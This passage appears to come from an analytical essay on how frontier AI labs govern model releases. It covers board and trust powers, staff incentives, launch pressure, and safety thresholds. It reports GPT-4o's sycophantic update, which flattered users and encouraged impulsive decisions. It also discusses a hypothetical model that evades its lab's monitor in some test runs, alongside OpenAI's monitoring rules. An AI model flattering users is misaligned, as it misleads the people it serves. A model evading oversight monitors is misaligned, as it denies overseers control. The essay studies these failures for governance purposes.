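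Evidence from banking on independent risk management is mixed. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) rated the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies. Those with higher ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and did better during it. Better-run banks may have been more likely to appoint strong risk officers, which could explain part of the difference. Also in 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

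AI labs have less experience with this. SaferAI, which rates their safety frameworks, gave them a median score of zero for both board risk committees and risk officers.

### Who signs at five companies

Companies' documents differ on who may approve or stop a model, and some name nobody. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required approval from both the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also shared its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors.

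OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to approve a model after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can overrule the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned approval to corporate governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, left approval to an unnamed leadership team. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provided for each main risk to have an owner but did not specify who approves a release.

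| Company | Who approves | Who advises or reviews | The board's stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal and outside experts | Receives reports; approves changes to the policy |
| OpenAI (2025) | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group | A foundation committee can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal councils | Safety and responsibility staff | None stated |
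| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | Research, product and other reviewers | None stated |
| xAI (2025) | Not stated | Owners of particular risks | None stated |

Companies revise these policies often, and later versions may divide the work differently. A board can also have powers that a safety policy does not mention, such as the power to replace the chief executive, which directors normally have. But a director who learns about a dangerous model only after its release cannot prevent that release, whatever powers the company's bylaws grant.

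Anthropic's rule looks like the stricter of the two-reviewer rules, which would let through 9 per cent of unsafe models instead of 30. In October 2024, however, the company appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-founded the company and had worked together for years. Their judgements are probably far from independent, which makes the second signature a weaker safeguard. On the other hand, a chief scientist will understand the evidence better than most risk officers would.

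The councils at Google DeepMind may well include more varied reviewers, but the framework did not specify which council must approve which model or whether one council could block another, so outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs everyone's agreement or just one approval. The difference could be as large as that between 9 and 51 per cent.

### OpenAI's board tests its power

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had formal control of the company, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

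Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to take up the offer (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after his dismissal. Three of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the board.

In 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, gave her account of why the board had fired Sam Altman. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board did not always know about the releases it was supposed to oversee.

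The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. Toner's complaint is compatible with the finding about trust, because a board that cannot trust what it hears about safety has a trust problem even if it has no objection to a particular model.

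A lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, over the company's turn towards profit produced more evidence. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written about Altman for the independent directors. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. At the trial in May 2026, Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for Altman's dismissal, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported.

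Murati's recorded testimony supported part of this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

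Much of the directors' evidence reached them through Sutskever, who got much of his from Murati, so it was less independent than it may have seemed. Both then signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever also voted to bring Altman back and said he regretted the dismissal, according to ABC7 News. Their change of mind does not show that the evidence was false, since both may have feared that the company would collapse. But it left the remaining directors defending a decision that their two main sources no longer supported.

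The directors also failed to persuade the people whose cooperation they needed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and described the dismissal as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little. A fuller explanation might have won over some employees, though probably not enough while Microsoft was offering everyone a job.

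The board could dismiss a chief executive but could not keep the company together afterwards. That outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was right given what the board knew. It also does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a single release, which is a much smaller step and would not force employees to choose between their directors and their leader.

OpenAI has since created a narrower power of this kind. It reorganised in October 2025, but its non-profit foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

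Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. This gives the foundation two directors with less reason to favour a launch. The committee still needs to hear about faults in time, and it gets most of its information from the company it oversees.

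### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic tried to protect its mission from investors while it still had few of them. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the Trust at first chose one of five directors, with the right to choose two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust also received advance notice of certain major board actions.

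By October 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of seven directors. Common shareholders elected two, and holders of preferred shares, most of them investors, elected one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since May. Because the Trust had not filled it, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The Trust had therefore lost its working majority, and the company's certificate let the chief executive break a tie.

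Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Trust keeps its right to elect a majority of directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9 per cent and, according to the filing, will generally be unable to affect any outcome.

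The founders could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep control, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If a majority of them cannot agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The listing also introduced a check on the Trust. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires the nominating committee to be independent,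 but exempts companies controlled by a single holder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

Without the designated seat, the Trust would have three directors it chose freely, and the founders would have three. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. In 2023 OpenAI's employees forced a reversal even though they had no formal say. Anthropic's employees have a vote on one seat, which might allow a similar conflict to be settled by a vote rather than a mass resignation. Whether this makes the company safer depends on what the employees want. Some might vote to protect a director the founders consider too cautious, and others to protect the value of their shares.

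The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their control protects Anthropic from investors who want a faster launch. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, which gives directors a legal reason to delay a profitable model. Neither protection helps if the founders misjudge a model.

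The trustees are the obvious people to catch such a mistake. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in fields including AI safety. The four now serving are a global health executive, a national security analyst, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outsiders may still notice problems that another AI researcher would miss, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the founders. They would need their own technical advisers, because otherwise they would rely on the same report as everyone else.

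According to the filing, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release, it would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with people who would. It could hardly do either in the nine days before the tester's launch. The board's own role is also uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. The Trust appears to have elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. They may be the Trust's quickest way to get a decision about a particular model.

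Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models, which could cost the company a great deal. He wanted to hold back in that case, but directors and trustees would face a harder test if the chief executive wanted to release a model they thought unsafe.

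## What people in AI labs are rewarded for

Most people who test, question or approve a model also gain when it launches. A tester's team may get a bonus for meeting the launch date, and a colleague who has doubts probably owns shares in the company. These incentives can affect even honest people, because people with too much to do tend to choose the work that somebody will notice.

### Paying for visible work

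Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay people whose jobs have several parts when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

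Suppose an engineer at a lab can spend the next hour checking a model, which is worth 3 to the lab, or helping to ship it, which is worth 2. Managers see all the value of shipping but only a third of the value of checking, because they don't see the accidents it prevents. A bonus based on visible output pays the engineer 1 for checking and 2 for shipping, so the engineer only ships. Over ten hours at the same values, the lab gets 20 instead of the 30 it would get from checking.

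In the general model, pay consists of a salary *b* plus a rate for each measure:

pay = *b* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are imperfect measures of shipping and checking. The engineer chooses the efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ that maximise

expected pay − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − ½*r* × variance of pay.

Here *C* is the burden of effort on the engineer and *r* is the engineer's dislike of risk. Because the burden depends on total effort, paying more for shipping draws time away from checking. The lab could raise the rate for checking too, but if *x*₂ is very noisy, that makes the engineer's pay depend heavily on chance. So the harder checking is to measure, the less the lab should pay for shipping. If nobody can measure checking at all, the best contract may be a flat salary, even though shipping is easy to count.

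A flat salary works only if people work reasonably hard without a bonus. That seems plausible in AI labs, where many people care about the work itself. The lab could instead pay more than double for each unit of checking it can see, but then an engineer might run a hundred standard tests rather than spend a week on one strange transcript.

### Shares, promotions and launch dates

Employees of AI labs often receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose one of them holds shares worth $5 million. A successful launch would raise their value by 10 per cent, and a disaster would make them worthless. On average the employee gains from the launch as long as the chance of disaster is below

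0.5 / (0.5 + 5) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the launch has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the company, it is worth about $445,000 to the employee on average, but if the chance is 10 per cent, the employee loses about $50,000 on average. Shares therefore give staff a reason to avoid ruining the company, but no reason to count harm to anyone else. Shares also make the lower estimate more pleasant to believe, and staff can keep quiet for fear of losing them.

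A stock market listing puts a new price on those shares every day, so staff can see at once what a delay costs them. Investors can also push a company to be careful if they think accidents will cost them money. The advocacy group Encode AI has publicised a letter warning investors about the safety record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The letter cites a Washington Post report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety in January 2026.

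Promotion probably favours launches too. A committee can easily credit someone for a product that millions of people use, but it is harder to credit someone for delaying a launch, because nobody knows what would have happened without the delay. Labs publish little about how they promote people, so it is hard to tell how strong this effect is.

A launch date can help a team finish its tests, but moving the date is embarrassing once executives have announced it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

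### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A year later, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what had gone wrong. The company published a longer account a few days later, on 2 May 2025.

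The sycophancy began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

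Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company then tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy.

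OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has not named the people who decided. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

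Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its measurements over its testers. That fits the multitask model well, since users' approval was easier to count than the testers' unease. But outcome bias makes the testers look wiser than they may have seemed at the time. A company that blocked every update that felt slightly off would block many good ones. It is easier to fault OpenAI for discussing sycophancy for so long without building a test for it.

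OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. It said it would change how it used feedback, to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to elicit them. In October it said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models.

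The pressure to please users continued. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but many users were attached to the old model, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The New York Times reported that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to relatives' suicides. In the first of these cases, OpenAI denied in court that it had caused the death. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

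### Rivals, mission and reputation

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A simple game shows why even two labs that would both prefer to be careful might rush. Suppose they split a market worth 10 if they launch together, but a lab that launches a month early takes all of it. Skipping that month of testing costs a lab 2 in expected accidents. One lab's payoffs are then:

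| | Rival tests for a month | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests for a month | 5 | 0 |
| Lab launches now | 8 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab gets 3 more by launching now than by waiting. Both labs therefore rush and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both waited. They could avoid this through an agreement that each can check or a law that binds both. A large enough penalty for accidents would also work, as would customers refusing to buy from careless labs. The game also leaves out executives' own values. Anthropic's pause in general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026, suggests that a lab may hold back without a binding law.

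A sense of mission encourages many employees to be careful. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, he found that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations (quoted in Willison). But employees who believe that the most careful lab must stay ahead can also come to see speed as part of the mission.

Researchers can choose where to work, so a lab that wants the best staff has a reason to protect its reputation by being careful, or at least by looking careful. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic that month. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers.

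Resignations can also make a lab less careful. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within one week in February. Their departures may have embarrassed the companies, but they also removed people who might have objected to the next launch.

### How many people work on safety

Staffing is one sign of what a lab values. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 per cent, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

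Olson called her estimate rough, and Mentat points out that it has no clear definition of safety work. Alignment research, attacking models to find faults, moderating users and policy work are different jobs. The share would be 1.7 per cent if a stricter count left out half of the 373, and 7 per cent if a looser one added 400 people. The average also does not show the large differences between labs, since OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three.

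Changing definitions make trends even harder to read. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at the company, which suggests that this group had shrunk by almost half. His count isn't comparable with the later figure of 200 safety staff, because he was counting a much narrower group.

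A reorganisation can change the number of people counted as safety staff without changing anyone's work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. This could bring safety staff closer to decisions about training, or make it easier to move them to other projects. A headcount would not show either effect, nor whether safety staff have enough computing power or can stop a launch.

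### Schedule pressure at Boeing

Aviation has far more experience with safety than AI does, and a regulator must certify each new type of airliner. Incentives still contributed to the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor and had not told pilots about the software.

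Boeing was under great pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a countdown clock in the 737 MAX programme's conference room. The general manager called the clock an "excitement generator". After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

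Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". That year managers rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training.

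The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

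In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping procedures, and recommended stopping the production line. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the armed forces would stop in such circumstances. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. The committee found no evidence that these factory problems contributed to either crash, but the episode shows how managers treated a warning.

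Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety", and that the company had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns. A joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. But incentives were only part of the cause. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and incomplete records of trouble on the previous flight.

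Everyone at Boeing could see a missed deadline, but passengers and pilots didn't discover the danger of relying on a single sensor until the aircraft was in service. Similarly, people in AI labs can see a delayed release more easily than a danger that may emerge after it, and in most countries no regulator has to approve a model before its release.

### Changing the rewards

A lab could defer part of its employees' pay for several years and cancel it if serious harm came to light. This would discourage them from hiding a danger until they had sold their shares. Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna (2021) found that British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system after regulators made them defer executives' pay, though more chief executives left voluntarily. Other banking reforms in the same period make it hard to isolate the effect of the pay rules.

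Deferred pay helps less when people don't recognise the danger. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the 2008 crisis. The chief executives had kept most of their shares and lost heavily. At a lab, deferred pay would also have to depend on harm to the public, because deferred shares would mostly give people a reason to protect the share price.

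Managers could also count safety work when they decide on promotions. In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. That same year, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing tied 60 per cent of the annual bonus for executives in its commercial aircraft division to safety and quality. Neither change had a comparison group, so it is hard to know how much they helped. Their effect also depends on what managers choose to measure.

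Low accident counts are an especially bad measure to reward. Suppose each member of a team of 20 gets $1,000 if nobody reports an injury all year. Anyone who reports one costs the team $20,000, and the whole team knows who it was. Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) studied a workplace where managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 per cent of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85 per cent had work-related symptoms. Workers gave several reasons for not reporting, including fear of reprisal, so the target may explain only part of the gap. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found little research on how safety bonuses affect reporting, although experts told it that some schemes could discourage reports.

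Even a company that counts its incidents honestly can overlook its most serious risk. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety, based on its overall incident rate, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. An AI lab that paid bonuses for having few incidents could make the same mistake. It would do better to reward staff for reporting and fixing faults, even though some would report trivial ones.

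Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating jobs that are easy to measure from those that are not. A lab could then pay its launch team bonuses and its testers flat salaries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends an independent audit function isolated from peer pressure. At Boeing, by contrast, the company's own employees represented the regulator. But testers who are too separate may learn about a design too late to change it.

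Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rules can replace bonuses. If a failed sycophancy test blocks a launch, the launch team has a reason to care about sycophancy even without a bonus for it.

A protected budget would keep safety teams from competing with products for money and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI later told US senators that its commitment had been to AI safety over several years, not to a single team. That definition could let it count much more work towards the 20 per cent.

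A budget therefore protects safety work only if the lab defines what counts and lets someone else check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate computing power, and gives figures for Anthropic itself. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

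## Rules set in advance and decisions under time pressure

A failed test can block a launch only if someone made that a rule beforehand. The tester's lab has no rule about models that evade its monitor, so it has nine days to decide how much evasion is too much. People who must make such decisions quickly tend to rely on what has worked before.

### What haste does to judgement

Experts can sometimes decide quickly and well. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of a response that usually works, and imagined carrying it out to check for problems. One commander ordered his crew out of a house because the living room was too hot and the fire too quiet compared with the fires he knew. The floor then collapsed, because the fire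 was in a basement he hadn't known about.

Klein was much more optimistic about intuition than Daniel Kahneman, and in 2009 they published a paper on when to trust it. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with good feedback. They also agreed that feeling confident is a poor sign that either condition holds.

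An executive deciding whether to release a new kind of model probably meets neither condition. The executive may have approved dozens of releases, but those models were weaker, and the usual feedback was that nothing terrible happened. The lab's engineers may still have excellent instincts about routine questions, such as whether a software update will crash the servers, because they see the results within minutes.

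In a 1981 paper on "threat rigidity", Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that organisations under threat take in less information and concentrate control in fewer people, so they rely on their most practised responses. This helps if the threat is familiar. If it is new, the practised response may be the wrong one, and AI labs have had the most practice at releasing models.

Staw and colleagues based their thesis on other people's studies, and later evidence is mixed. When Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested it in a business simulation in 1985, groups under threat used less information, but control did not become more concentrated. Research on losses suggests that people who face a certain loss often gamble to avoid it, so a chief executive who expects to lose the market might take an unusual risk instead of following the routine. In either case, it helps to work out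 what to do before the pressure starts.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a good model is worth 1 to the world, a bad one costs 100, and 2 per cent of models are bad. Releasing a model at once is worth, on average,

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

A test costs 0.2, mostly through delay, and catches 80 per cent of bad models, which the lab then withholds. A bad model now gets out only 0.4 per cent of the time, so testing first is worth

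0.98 × 1 − 0.004 × 100 − 0.2 = 0.38.

Holding the model back without a test is worth 0. The best choice changes with the figures:

| Change to the figures | Release at once | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.02 | 0.38 | Test |
| Only 0.2 per cent of models are bad | 0.80 | 0.76 | Release |
| A bad model costs 5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Release |
| The test costs 0.6 | −1.02 | −0.02 | Hold back |
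| The test catches 60 per cent | −1.02 | −0.02 | Hold back |
| A bad model costs 1,000 | −19.02 | −3.22 | Hold back |

Waiting for the test is not worthwhile if bad models are rare enough or do little enough harm. With the other figures unchanged, the test is worth running only if more than 0.25 per cent of models are bad. For a small fix to a model that people have used safely for months, the chance of a bad model might well be lower than that.

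If a rival is about to launch, the loss from waiting might be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and testing would no longer be worthwhile. But releasing the model untested is still worth −1.02, so the lab should hold it back. An executive's claim that the lab can't wait is a reason to launch only if bad models are rare or fairly harmless. If releasing a bad model causes a loss of 1,000, passing the current test is not enough to justify release, and the lab would need a test that catches more than 96 per cent of bad models.

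The example assumes that the test never blocks a good model. If it blocked 10 per cent of good models, testing first would be worth 0.28. The example also counts harm to everyone. A lab that would bear only 1 of the 100 units of harm would gain 0.96 by releasing at once and 0.78 by testing first, so out of self-interest it would skip the test.

### How a threshold works

Companies use their frontier safety frameworks to try to settle such questions in advance. A complete threshold has five parts: a dangerous capability that triggers it, a test for that capability, a required safeguard, someone who decides whether the safeguard is good enough, and any exceptions.

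The tester's lab could have set a rule months ago that any model that evades the monitor in more than 2 of 200 test runs (1 per cent) can't be launched until a second monitor is in place. The new model evaded it in 3 runs, so the launch would stop. The lab would also need to decide in advance how many times the 200-run test can be done. A model that evades the monitor 2 per cent of the time would pass one test by luck about 24 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of the time if the launch team could do the test three times and keep the best result.

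OpenAI has adopted a rule for emergencies in its own research systems. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The teams therefore do not have to prove that the danger is real before pausing it.

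OpenAI uses two capability levels for its models, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a High model, and also while it is developing a Critical one. Until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development".

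The Critical threshold had its first real use in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical hacking capabilities, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

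OpenAI's threshold led to stricter monitoring and security within weeks. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves much to the judgement of whoever signs the decision.

Google DeepMind's wording leaves similar room for discretion. In its own summary, the company undertakes to prepare plans that "ensure severe risks are mitigated when such capability levels are attained". The April 2026 version of its framework added a security standard to protect models against insiders and against well-resourced criminals and other non-state groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new version an improvement but says its governance section is thin and it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

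### Anthropic drops an unconditional promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards.

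Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, keeps the thresholds but attaches two lists of measures to them: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more demanding ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Of the more demanding measures, the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

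Anthropic's reason is that the total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics replied that the old promise had been clear and unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did the same, it could have written that in 2023. They have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and it is hardest to keep when rivals do not pause. Some people may also have relied on the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice.

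If Anthropic would have kept its promise and stopped while its rivals raced ahead, the change took an important protection away from the public. But if it would have found a way round the promise, an honest statement of weaker intentions may be better, because governments can see that they need to act.

Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match its rivals' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals can make such an argument.

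Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. That may be the most likely case, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

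If two labs already sell a model that helps criminals build a weapon, a third such model may add very little risk, so measuring risk against competitors makes sense for a single company. But each of the three labs can truthfully make this argument about its own model, and criminals can still get help from any of them. Anthropic reduces this danger by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report in which such an argument plays a major role. Anthropic must also explain the comparison with rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation.

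### When a rule should change

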